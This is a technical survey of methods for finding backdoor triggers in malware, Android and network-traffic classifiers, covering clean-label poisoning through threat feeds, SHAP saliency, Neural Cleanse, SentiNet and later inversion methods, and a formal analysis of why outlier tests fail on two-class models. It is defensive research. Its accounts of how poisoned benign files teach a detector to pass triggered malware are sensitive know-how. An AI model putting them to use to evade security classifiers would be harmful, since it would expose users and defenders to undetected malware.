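# Finding Backdoor Triggers in Malware, Android and Network-Traffic Classifiers by Saliency and Reverse-Engineering

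## Backdoors, triggers and the data security classifiers read

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, the trigger usually causes any input to be given one label chosen by the attacker, the target class. Security software relies heavily on classifiers. Antivirus products use them to judge a program before it runs, and intrusion detection systems use them to detect attacks in network traffic. An attacker who knows the trigger for such a model can add it to malware or attack traffic, which the model will then label harmless.

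A defender with a malware or traffic classifier that may have been poisoned wants to know whether it has a trigger and, if so, what the trigger is. Accuracy on held-out samples cannot expose a backdoor, because the backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*). In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained Windows malware classifiers with 1% poisoned data and varied how they built the trigger. On one dataset, the weakest variant got about 6% of malware past the model and the strongest about 99%, yet accuracy on clean files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0% across all variants.

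Research on image classifiers has produced two ways to look for the trigger itself. Trigger localization scores an input's features by how much each contributed to the decision, then looks for the trigger among those with high scores. Trigger reverse-engineering (also called trigger inversion) uses an optimizer to find a small change that sends many different inputs to one class, then checks whether that change is suspiciously small. It is unclear whether either method should work on executables, phone apps or records of network traffic.

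### How the poison gets in

Malware keeps changing, so vendors have to keep retraining their classifiers on fresh samples. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, put the number of labelled files needed at tens to hundreds of millions. Vendors often get these files from crowdsourced threat feeds, where any user, including an attacker, can upload a file.

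An uploader cannot choose the label, because the platforms run a pool of antivirus engines over each file and the labels come from the engines' verdicts. For example, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built the *EMBER2024* dataset from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. They label a file benign if no product detects it on a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more unrelated products do. They discard anything in between.

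Clean-label poisoning gets around this by leaving the labels correct. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the engines correctly label them benign. When the vendor trains on these programs, the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware. The target class is "benign" because the attacker benefits only when the model mistakes malware for harmless software. Severi and colleagues scanned their altered harmless programs with two commercial antivirus engines, and none of the programs' labels changed. In one of their attacks, they poisoned 6,000 files (1% of the training set) with an eight-feature trigger, and the model then caught less than 3% of the malware carrying it. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1%.

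Other routes fit malware vendors less well. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that antivirus companies mostly train in-house and seldom start from a public pretrained model. For network traffic, *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) considers a buyer who gets a finished detector from a security company that may have planted the backdoor. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with limited control over the training data, and reports working backdoors after poisoning as little as 0.001% of it. A vendor poisoned through a feed still has the bad training samples and can search for them, whereas a buyer has only the model.

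### What the models read

Security classifiers read much less uniform data than image classifiers do. An image is a grid of pixels, all on the same scale, any of which can change slightly without harm. In the table below, the Windows values come from a sample file that *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) prints in full, and the Android values follow an example in *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). The raw-byte and traffic values are invented for illustration.

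| Input | Part of one row | Full row |
|---|---|---|
| Windows executable (EMBER) | file size 33,334; imported functions 41; has a signature 0; text strings 170; entropy of the code section 6.37 | 2,381 mostly numeric features |
| Android app (Drebin) | telephony hardware 1; wifi hardware 0; SEND_SMS permission 1; DELETE_PACKAGES permission 0 | about 545,000 yes/no features |
| Raw bytes | 77, 90, 144, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, … | one value from 0 to 255 per byte |
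| Network flow (NetFlow) | bytes in 1,240; bytes out 5,310; packets in 9; duration 412 ms; minimum time-to-live 64; maximum time-to-live 64 | 43 numeric features |

EMBER is a benchmark dataset of Windows programs whose feature format is now widely used outside the dataset. The format represents each program as a vector of numbers computed from the file without running it. Some entries are direct measurements, such as the file size, and 256 of them record what share of the file each byte value makes up. Many more come from feature hashing. There are too many possible function names to give each its own column, so a hash function assigns every imported function to one of 1,024 bins, and the vector records the bins. Two unrelated functions can land in the same bin, and nobody can recover a function's name from the bin number alone.

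The length of the vector depends on the version. Severi and colleagues used version 1, which has 2,351 features. Version 2 added a group describing the file's data directories (*Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, 2022) and has 2,381 features. Joyce and colleagues introduced version 3, which has 2,568.

Drebin is a malware detector for Android whose feature format other researchers have adopted. It collects eight sets of text strings from an app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware, permissions and components it uses, and four from the code, including calls to sensitive system functions and network addresses. Every string seen in any app becomes a column, and an app gets a 1 in the columns for the strings it contains. An app of *m* bytes can contain at most *m* strings, so nearly all of its 545,000 entries are zero. The original detector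 is a linear model. It gives each feature *s* a weight *w<sub>s</sub>*, adds up the weights of the features present, and calls the app malicious if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*:

f(x) = Σ<sub>s∈x</sub> w<sub>s</sub> > t

A model can also skip hand-made features and read the file's bytes directly. MalConv, a neural network that Anderson and Roth used as a comparison, works this way. The processor executing the file treats byte values as codes rather than quantities, so the byte 144 is not "slightly more" than 143.

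Traffic classifiers mostly work on flows. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) defines a flow as a sequence of packets between two endpoints that share the same addresses, ports and protocol. NetFlow is the industry-standard format for summarizing flows. Sarhan and colleagues chose 43 numeric NetFlow fields, all taken from packet headers, so the fields are available even when the contents are encrypted. They include counts, durations and the time-to-live, a counter in each packet that routers lower by one at every hop. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) added ten timing fields, including the average gap between packets in each direction. The original version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset that Spelter and colleagues used, has its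 own columns instead.

### From a vector back to a file

The vectors a classifier reads make up the feature space, and the real programs, apps and packet streams they are computed from make up the problem space. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the link as a mapping φ that turns an object *z* into a vector *x* = φ(*z*). For software, this mapping generally has no inverse and no gradient. An optimizer can easily produce a new vector, but there may be no program that maps to it.

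Adding an unused permission to an Android app takes one line in the manifest and doesn't change the app's behaviour. Removing a permission may break the app. For example, an app that sends text messages needs SEND_SMS, and the sending call fails without it. A permission feature can therefore safely change from 0 to 1, but a 1 may have to stay. Pierazzi and colleagues write such rules as limits on the change δ to each feature, δ<sub>lb</sub> ≤ δ ≤ δ<sub>ub</sub>. The lower limit is zero for an add-only feature.

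A trigger is realizable if someone can put it into a real file, app or packet stream without breaking what that object does. The edit usually also changes features it wasn't meant to change. Appending a block of zeros to a Windows program, for example, increases the file size, but it also raises the share of zero bytes and lowers the share of every other byte value. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. They also say that a realistic edit should keep the program working, look plausible to a human analyst and survive routine cleaning. An unused permission might not survive, since a simple check can find and remove it.

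Severi and colleagues found that an attacker can realistically control few EMBER features by editing a program. They dropped every hashed feature, because steering a hash bin this way is very hard, and had 35 left. Removing features that depend on one another left 17 (adding a writable section, for example, also raises the total number of sections). Their editing tool did not work on every file, and 61–66% of the malware samples it altered kept their malicious function in a test environment. Utomo and colleagues also limited their changes to 17 features on the 2018 EMBER data, but they changed only the feature vectors and never built the altered programs, so their success rates apply only to the feature space.

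A trigger in network traffic can be much simpler. The time-to-live rarely varies within a normal flow. Bachl and colleagues found variation in only 7 of more than two million flows in one dataset. Their trigger changes the value by one in the first packet of an attack. Real network equipment can send such packets, and the attack still works. This changes the mean, the standard deviation and the minimum or maximum of the time-to-live, and the backdoored models almost always responded to it.

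### Scoring features with SHAP

Feature attribution, or saliency, scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. In Drebin's linear model, the weights provide these scores, and Arp and colleagues used the largest ones to tell phone users why the detector had flagged an app. Attribution is harder when features interact. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) handles interactions with a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among players. It measures how much the prediction changes when one feature's value becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the values could become known.

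In a made-up example, an Android model's average malware score is 0.40, and an app has two notable features, the SEND_SMS permission and an obscure permission P that is a trigger. The expected score is 0.90 if we know only that the app has SEND_SMS, 0.20 if we know only that it has P, and 0.10 if we know it has both.

- If SEND_SMS comes first, it adds 0.50, and P then takes away 0.80.
- If P comes first, it takes away 0.20, and SEND_SMS then takes away another 0.10.

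Averaged over the two orders, SEND_SMS gets +0.20 and P gets −0.50. The scores account for the whole prediction, 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is what Severi and colleagues express in general form as

g(x) = φ<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

where φ<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and φ<sub>j</sub> the contribution of feature *j*. Positive scores push towards "malware" and negative ones towards "benign". A defender trying to locate a trigger would look for something like P, a feature with no obvious bearing on safety and a large negative score. (Severi and colleagues use the same scores for the opposite purpose, to pick features that will make a good trigger.)

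### Why the image methods may not carry over

Discrete features are an obstacle for optimizers developed on images, which take many small steps, such as making a pixel 3% brighter. An app either has a permission or doesn't, so the optimizer has to work with fractions and round them at the end, or search combinations of discrete values directly.

Ignoring functional constraints causes a different problem. A search may then find that deleting the SEND_SMS permission makes malware look benign. This could be true of the model but useless as a description of the trigger, because text-message malware can't work without that permission.

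A trigger can also be spread over many features that each have little influence. If fifty permissions shared P's −0.50 equally, each would score −0.01 and would not stand out from the app's ordinary features. This is a realistic worry, since Severi and colleagues used triggers of up to 128 features against a neural network. Spelter and colleagues found that an image method for reconstructing triggers did not transfer directly to traffic data. They search one feature at a time because flow features differ so much in scale and meaning, but they acknowledge that a trigger distributed over several features may dilute the signal from each.

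### Flagging a model, naming its trigger, removing it

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Malware papers often narrow this definition. Utomo and colleagues count only malware that a clean model would have caught, so that files it would have missed anyway do not inflate the rate. Severi and colleagues report the complement, the model's remaining accuracy on triggered malware, so their "under 3%" corresponds to an ASR above 97%.

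ASR measures how well a trigger works, while the usual measure for a detector that sorts backdoored models from clean ones is AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives two backdoored models suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four backdoored-clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

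A detector can achieve a high AUC without identifying the trigger. Yang and colleagues ran a detector called MNTD against the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' attack and got an AUC of 0.919. MNTD is a classifier trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones, so it can flag a model but does not identify the features that make up the trigger. Wang's talk *Neural Cleanse*, on a well-known method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers, lists the defender's aims separately: determining whether the model is infected, finding the target label, finding the trigger, and patching the model.

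Clean models also react strongly to some features, so a strong reaction is not enough to identify the trigger. A small pattern that flips a model's output without having been planted is called a natural trigger. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned a traffic classifier through the rate of backward packets, their search for the smallest effective change ranked that feature only 21st. Four ordinary timing features ranked highest, and each could push at least 80% of attack flows into the benign class with a much smaller change. The planted feature ranked first only after they compared the model with a baseline trained on a small set of trusted data, and few defenders can count on having such data.

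Finding a backdoor's trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for removing the backdoor. Bachl and colleagues pruned rarely used branches from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. This reduced the backdoor's success to close to zero on one dataset, but about 30% remained on the other. In their neural network, plotting the model's output against the variation in time-to-live revealed the backdoor, but pruning neurons did not remove it, and continuing to train on clean data took more computation than training a new network.

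They nonetheless regard detecting a backdoor as just as effective as removing it, since an owner who distrusts a model can often get another from a different source. That is reasonable for a buyer, but a vendor whose own data feed was poisoned would retrain on the same files and get the same backdoor unless it could pick out the poisoned samples. Knowing what the trigger looks like helps a great deal in finding them.

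## How triggers are found in image classifiers

Methods for finding triggers in image classifiers use either reverse-engineering, which starts from the model, or localization, which usually starts from one suspicious input. The methods below date from 2018 to 2023. Work on malware and network traffic borrows from them, so it helps to know which steps only make sense for images.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

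Most later reverse-engineering methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang et al. introduced in 2019. It is for someone who has received a trained neural network and has some correctly labelled clean images but has never seen the trigger.

The method relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean model call every traffic sign a stop sign normally takes large changes to the images. If the model has a backdoor with "stop sign" as its target class, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the target class *t*, written δ<sub>t</sub>, therefore can't be larger than the trigger *T*, and it should be much smaller than the change needed for any other class *i*:

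δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ |T| ≪ δ<sub>i</sub>

The left half follows if the trigger works on every image. The right half assumes the attacker picked a trigger much smaller than the natural differences between classes.

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two grids the size of the image. The pattern *d* holds a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original colour the pattern replaces. Stamping the trigger on an image *x* gives, pixel by pixel,

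A(x, m, d) = (1 − m)·x + m·d

A pixel with brightness 100, a pattern value of 200 and a mask value of 0.25 becomes 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. The attacks Wang's team considered replace pixels outright, so their masks contain only zeros and ones. The search allows fractions so its optimizer can adjust the mask gradually.

For a suspected target class y<sub>t</sub>, the optimizer adjusts *m* and *d* to minimize

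ℓ(y<sub>t</sub>, f(A(x, m, d))) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f is the model, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model's prediction for the stamped image is far from y<sub>t</sub>. The second term penalizes the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is simply the number of pixels the trigger covers. Without the penalty, the optimizer could repaint the whole image as a stop sign. The weight λ sets how much size counts, and the algorithm keeps adjusting it so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in the target class.

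The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search has to run once for every class. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, this took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang's team cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping the searches early and finishing them only for the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 chosen at random for comparison.

### Comparing the classes

Every class yields some trigger, even in a clean model, because a large enough change can force any label. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose trigger is far smaller than the others. It measures "far" with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. A class with trigger size *s* gets the anomaly index

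|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large triggers because they mean that inputs are hard to force into the class.

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the searches return triggers covering 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20 pixels. The median is 99.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 79.5, so the MAD is 2.5. The class with the 20-pixel trigger scores 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21.4. The next-highest score is about 1.5, for the class with the 105-pixel trigger. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the 20-pixel trigger a score of only about 3, because it pulls the mean down to 92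 and raises the standard deviation to 24.

The test judges each class against the rest, so it needs plenty of classes, most of them clean. (It can't work at all on a model with two classes, such as "malware" and "benign", for reasons the next section works through.)

In the 2019 experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method identified the correct target class in all six, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other people in the 1,283-person model and one in another face model. Six models is a small sample, and the planted triggers were small. Four were white squares covering about 1% of the image, and the other two covered 7%.

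### The recovered trigger and the planted one

The search looks for the smallest trigger that works, which may differ from the one the attacker planted. Wang's team made four of their models with BadNets, an attack that stamps a pattern on some training images and changes their labels. In these models, the recovered trigger was always in the same place as the original, though sometimes much smaller. In a model trained on 65 celebrities' faces, it covered about 171 pixels, while the original covered 576. The other two models came from an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons in the network. Their recovered triggers looked different from the originals and were in a different part of the image. One covered about 311 pixels instead of 3,481 but still forced the target label on nearly every image.

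How much this matters depends on what the defender does next. In that last model, the team switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of the neurons off, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the planted one still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining worked much better: the team added the recovered trigger to some training images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one more pass. The planted trigger's success rate then fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. A rough copy of the trigger was good enough for retraining, but a pattern in the wrong place would be little help to a vendor searching its training files for the poisoned ones.

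The search can also miss the backdoor and return a natural trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target class was "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse returned something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time, and otherwise a pattern that probably represented a wing. For the class "deer", it returned what looked like an antler. Wings and antlers are good evidence for their classes, but the optimizer doesn't distinguish such evidence from a planted trigger. Neural Cleanse also needed a lot of data. For triggers covering 6% of the image, it detected about 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 training images, and 20% with one image per class.

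Large triggers are also hard to detect, because they make the target class look like the others. On 32 × 32 pixel images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, Wang's team found that the outlier test stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14, about a fifth of the image. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on their ten-class photographs, where Neural Cleanse detected no triggers covering more than 6% of the image. This difference fits the explanation from Wang's team that a model with more classes usually needs larger changes to force images into a clean class, which leaves more room for a large trigger to stand out.

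The test also failed when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, because small trigger sizes were then no longer unusual. The individual searches still recovered every trigger correctly, and a person could have spotted them in the results.

### Cutting out the part that decides

Localization needs a saliency map, which for an image is a heatmap of the areas that pushed the model towards its answer. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) use a technique called Grad-CAM to make one. A late layer of an image network contains a stack of coarse grids A<sub>k</sub>, each of which responds to some kind of visual detail in different parts of the picture. Grad-CAM works out how much each grid affects the score of the predicted class, uses the average effect α<sub>k</sub> as a weight, and adds the grids up:

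heat = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>)

A hot region alone proves little, since a clean image of a stop sign has one too. SentiNet tests whether the region carries its label with it:

1. It cuts out the area where the heat exceeds 15% of the maximum. It also tries versions with the parts that support other likely classes removed, because the heatmap of a face with a trigger often covers both the trigger and the face.
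2. It pastes the cut-out on a set of clean images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many get the suspicious label.
3. It pastes the same shape again, filled with random noise, and records how confident the model remains.

The noise is a control, because a large cut-out can change the model's output just by covering the object underneath, and in that case noise of the same shape will affect the output too. A trigger changes the labels of many images when pasted onto them, but noise of the same shape has little effect. SentiNet learns the usual range of both measurements from clean images and flags any input whose measurements fall outside it.

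On a face-recognition model with a planted trigger, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and raised false alarms on 0.3% of clean images. It did worse on a road-sign model whose trigger, a yellow flower, made it misread stop signs. There SentiNet caught 114 of 134 attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarser heatmap, so the cut-outs included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower.

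The SentiNet paper also tests an unpoisoned network. Other researchers had designed a patch that makes ordinary image classifiers see a toaster, and it fooled this network on 338 of 400 images. SentiNet flagged 333 of those. This is useful for blocking attacks, but a positive result doesn't show whether someone planted a trigger or the model already had a weakness.

An attacker who knows about SentiNet could try to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. Chou and colleagues optimized patches to fool the classifier while keeping their heatmap values low, and at most about 10% did both. However, they ran this test on a clean network. An attacker who poisons the training data also influences which features the model learns to rely on, and may find it easier to hide the trigger.

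*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also starts with a Grad-CAM heatmap but skips the pasting. It is meant for systems such as self-driving cars, which have to act on an image even if it looks suspicious. Februus covers the region the heatmap highlights with a plain box, has a generative network paint in what was probably there, and gives the repaired image to the classifier. Leaving the box unfilled lowered accuracy by up to 10%. On four image tasks, attack success fell from 100% to 0.25% or less, and accuracy on clean images dropped by less than two percentage points. Februus treats every image this way, so it never has to decide whether one contains a trigger. It was weaker against a backdoor that works only on some people's faces, where attacks still succeeded 15% of the time.

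Saliency can also help when no triggered input is available. In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) use only clean images to compute a heatmap for each class, showing which pixels would raise that class's score. They expected the map for a backdoor's target class to highlight the trigger's usual position even when the trigger was absent. The method measures each map's total heat, its roughness, and how much it changes between images, then combines these into one number per class. It looks for an unusually low number using the same MAD test as Neural Cleanse.

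NeuronInspect worked better than Neural Cleanse on large triggers. On four traffic-sign models with 14 × 14 triggers, it gave the target class an index of 3.5 to 3.7, while Neural Cleanse gave it 1.4 to 1.9 and missed all four. NeuronInspect also took about a tenth of the time. Its most informative measure was how little the map changed across images. Used alone, that measure found the target class, though with two false alarms. Neither total heat nor roughness found it on its own. The experiments used only one target class in each of two datasets, so it is hard to know how well the results generalize.

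### What a defender has to have

| Method | Needs, besides the model | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean labelled images | The target class and a candidate trigger |
| NeuronInspect | Clean images | The target class |
| SentiNet | Clean images and an input with the trigger | The suspicious region of that input |
| Februus | Clean unlabelled images and an input with the trigger | A repaired version of that input |

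All four methods need access to the model's internals because they compute gradients. Huang and colleagues object that methods like SentiNet come too late, since a defender who has a triggered input is already under attack. This criticism is fair for a buyer, but less so for a malware-detection vendor that still has its poisoned training files.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, sort image defences by whether they work on the inputs, the model or the training set. They warn that each usually works well only in the circumstances it was designed for. For example, the vendor could compute saliency scores for its training files before any attack takes place, but under clean-label poisoning the files with the trigger are harmless programs. SentiNet looks for a region that overrides the rest of the image, but the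 trigger in these files has nothing to override, and it has to stand out among genuine reasons for calling the program benign.

### Assumptions that come from images

These methods rely on five assumptions, some more heavily than others:

- The trigger is small. Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor only through the small size of its trigger, and SentiNet has difficulty with large patches because they cover up the object underneath.
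- The trigger is in one piece. SentiNet is designed for a compact region, although it usually found both patches when an image had two. NeuronInspect favours smooth maps. Neural Cleanse is less strict, because the L1 norm counts covered pixels wherever they are, but nearly all its test triggers were compact shapes. In a list of Android permissions, "in one piece" means nothing, since the order of the columns is arbitrary.
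- The trigger is the same for every input. Neural Cleanse fits one mask and one pattern to all the images at once, and SentiNet expects a region from one image to work on others.
- Anyone can change any pixel to any value. A stamped image may look odd, but it is still an image that the model can read.
- There are many classes. Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect need them for the outlier test. SentiNet's count also becomes harder to read with two classes, because half of a balanced test set has the suspicious label before anything is pasted on it.

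### Loosening the assumptions

Later inversion methods dealt mainly with triggers that are large or that change from image to image. A photo filter used as a trigger, for example, alters every pixel, and by a different amount in each image, so no single mask and pattern can describe it.

ABS (2019) raises the activity of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score of some class rises sharply whatever the input. A neuron that detects a strong natural feature can also have this effect, so ABS then tries to reverse-engineer a trigger that works through that neuron, and reports a backdoor only if it succeeds. Liu and colleagues tested it on 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones. With one image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, including some that used photo filters as triggers. ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to set off the backdoor, and Liu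 and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail against attacks that need several neurons acting together.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Zhenting Wang and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern. Its method, FeatureRE, lets the trigger be any transformation of the image and represents it with a neural network. The transformed images must stay fairly close to the originals, and they must all produce nearly the same values in a small group of the classifier's internal features, by default at most 5% of them. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if setting those features to those values sends more than 80% of inputs to one class.

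They compared it with ABS and with K-Arm, which uses the same basic optimization as Neural Cleanse. Each test had 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Share of models classified correctly (2022) | Fixed patch | Photo filter | Warped image | Pattern that varies by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| ABS | 95% | 83% | 78% | 58% |
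| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

K-Arm was perfect when its assumption held but no better than guessing on photo filters. FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65% when Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored model to mix the trigger's internal features with ordinary ones. This training also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images to 87%, compared with 94% for a model with an ordinary backdoor.

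FeatureRE also uses a fixed 80% threshold, so it doesn't need to compare classes with one another. In theory, this makes it more suitable than Neural Cleanse for a two-class model. But without that comparison, it has no baseline for how easily a trigger can be found for a clean class, so a strong natural trigger could pass the threshold too. In the tests above, it wrongly flagged one clean model in 20, but all of those models had ten classes.

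The same group went further with Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*. They reasoned that a complicated trigger may be a simple patch in some other representation of the image, so UNICORN searches for the representation as well. If T converts an image to that representation and T<sup>−1</sup> converts it back, the triggered image is

x′ = T<sup>−1</sup>((1 − m)·T(x) + m·d)

Without T, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN uses one neural network for T and another for its inverse. Against a backdoor that warps the image slightly, the trigger UNICORN recovered worked on 99.95% of test images, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse. As the earlier experiments showed, a trigger can work well without being the planted one, so the higher rate doesn't show that UNICORN recovered the planted trigger.

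UNICORN handles the widest range of triggers of these methods, but it depends on images in ways the others don't. It needs to convert the altered representation back into a valid input, and it requires the result to score as visually similar to the original on a standard measure. A feature vector generally can't be turned back into a working program, and two programs that do the same thing don't have to be similar in any way such a score could measure.

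All of these results are at least three years old, and nearly all come from models that researchers poisoned themselves with attacks they already knew. The US government's TrojAI programme, which helped fund FeatureRE and UNICORN, has since also tested detectors on Android apps and network traffic. New work in 2026, including Spelter and colleagues' search for triggers in traffic classifiers, still started from reverse-engineering.

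## Formal analysis: two classes, discrete features and functional constraints

Trigger searches face a different problem from each of three conditions: there are only two classes, features are yes/no, and files must keep working. Small made-up models are enough to show most of these problems.

### Two sizes have no outlier

Neural Cleanse flags a class whose trigger is far smaller than the others. Suppose its searches on a two-class model return triggers of sizes *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is the median of those two equal distances, so it is (b − a)/2 again. Both classes therefore get an anomaly index of

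[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With two classes, the trigger sizes cancel out of the index, so a model with triggers of 2 and 200 features gets the same index as one with triggers of 199 and 200. This index is below the threshold of 2, so every two-class model passes as clean. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. It also applies to NeuronInspect, which uses the same test.

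A different measure of spread wouldn't help. Shifting and rescaling can turn any two different numbers into 0 and 1, so a test that ignores scale and starting point gives the same result for every such pair. Comparing the two sizes directly avoids this problem, but they need not be equal in a clean model. Making malware look harmless may naturally require a much larger change than making harmless software look malicious, or the reverse.

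With a third class, the index becomes informative again but is still not reliable. For example, sizes of 90, 98 and 100 have a median of 98 and a MAD of 2, so the class with size 90 scores 8 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 2.7. The test would flag that class even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Judging each class separately

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid comparing classes. Their statistic, expected transferability (ET), measures how often a change that flips one input also flips another. On a malware classifier, the procedure would be:

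1. Take a small set of clean malware samples. For one sample *x*, search for the smallest change that makes the model call it benign.
2. Apply that change to all the other samples and list those that flip too.
3. Repeat the search from new random starting points until four in a row add nothing to the list.
4. Divide the length of the list by the number of other samples, then average this share over every choice of *x*.

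Formally, let T(x) be the set of samples that flip under some change close to the smallest one for *x*. For two malware samples X and Y drawn at random,

ET = P(Y ∈ T(X))

The method reports a backdoor if ET is above 1/2. To see why, let P<sub>both</sub> be the chance that each sample's change flips the other, and P<sub>neither</sub> the chance that neither does. X's change is as likely to flip Y as Y's is to flip X, and the two chances add up to 1 − P<sub>neither</sub> + P<sub>both</sub>. Halving the sum gives

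ET = 1/2 + (P<sub>both</sub> − P<sub>neither</sub>)/2

A planted trigger is a small change that works on nearly every input, so it should make P<sub>both</sub> large. In a clean image classifier, the smallest change for one image rarely works on another, so P<sub>neither</sub> should be more than half. Xiang and colleagues checked this on a few image classifiers but could not prove it in general.

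They tested ET on 145 two-class problems made from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. When the trigger was a faint pattern added to the image, ET detected 136 of 145 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 145 clean ones. When the trigger was a patch and ET used Neural Cleanse's search, it detected 103 of 105 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. Raw trigger size could also separate backdoored from clean models within one dataset, but the cut-off depended on the dataset. For example, masks for 96 × 96 images were generally larger than masks for 32 × 32 images. The ET threshold of 1/2 worked for all six datasets.

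The method may not work for yes/no features. Xiang's team proves that P<sub>both</sub> falls towards zero as the searches become more exact, but the proof assumes continuous data. Two samples can share a near-smallest change only if their smallest changes are almost the same size. This is rare when sizes vary continuously, but ties are common when size is a count of added permissions.

The method can flag a clean linear model like Drebin's, whose summed weights give a logit that is positive for malware and negative for benign. For example, three malware samples might have logits of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the model might have several features with a weight of −0.8 each that none of the samples contains. The first two samples each need two of these features added to be classified as benign, and the third needs four. The change for either of the first two flips the other but not the third, while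 the third's change flips both of the others. The shares of other samples flipped are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so ET is 0.67 and the method flags the model. In a linear model like this, the change for the sample with the higher logit always works on the other one, so P<sub>neither</sub> is zero and ET can't fall below 1/2. A neural network may not behave this way, but the threshold would have to be tested again on malware features before anyone relied on it.

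### Rounding a fractional trigger

Gradient-based searches usually handle yes/no features by relaxation, which means letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and rounding the result.

Suppose a malware sample has a logit of +4 and lacks ten features that each have a weight of −1. A relaxed mask with 0.45 on each of the ten gives

4 − 10 × 0.45 = −0.5

so the search has apparently found a trigger. But every 0.45 rounds to 0, which leaves an empty trigger and a logit of +4. Rounding everything above 0.4 up to 1 would add all ten features, when any five are enough.

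An optimizer can easily end up with such a mask. The ten features have the same gradient, so their mask entries grow together if they start at equal values. The size penalty doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on the sum of the entries.

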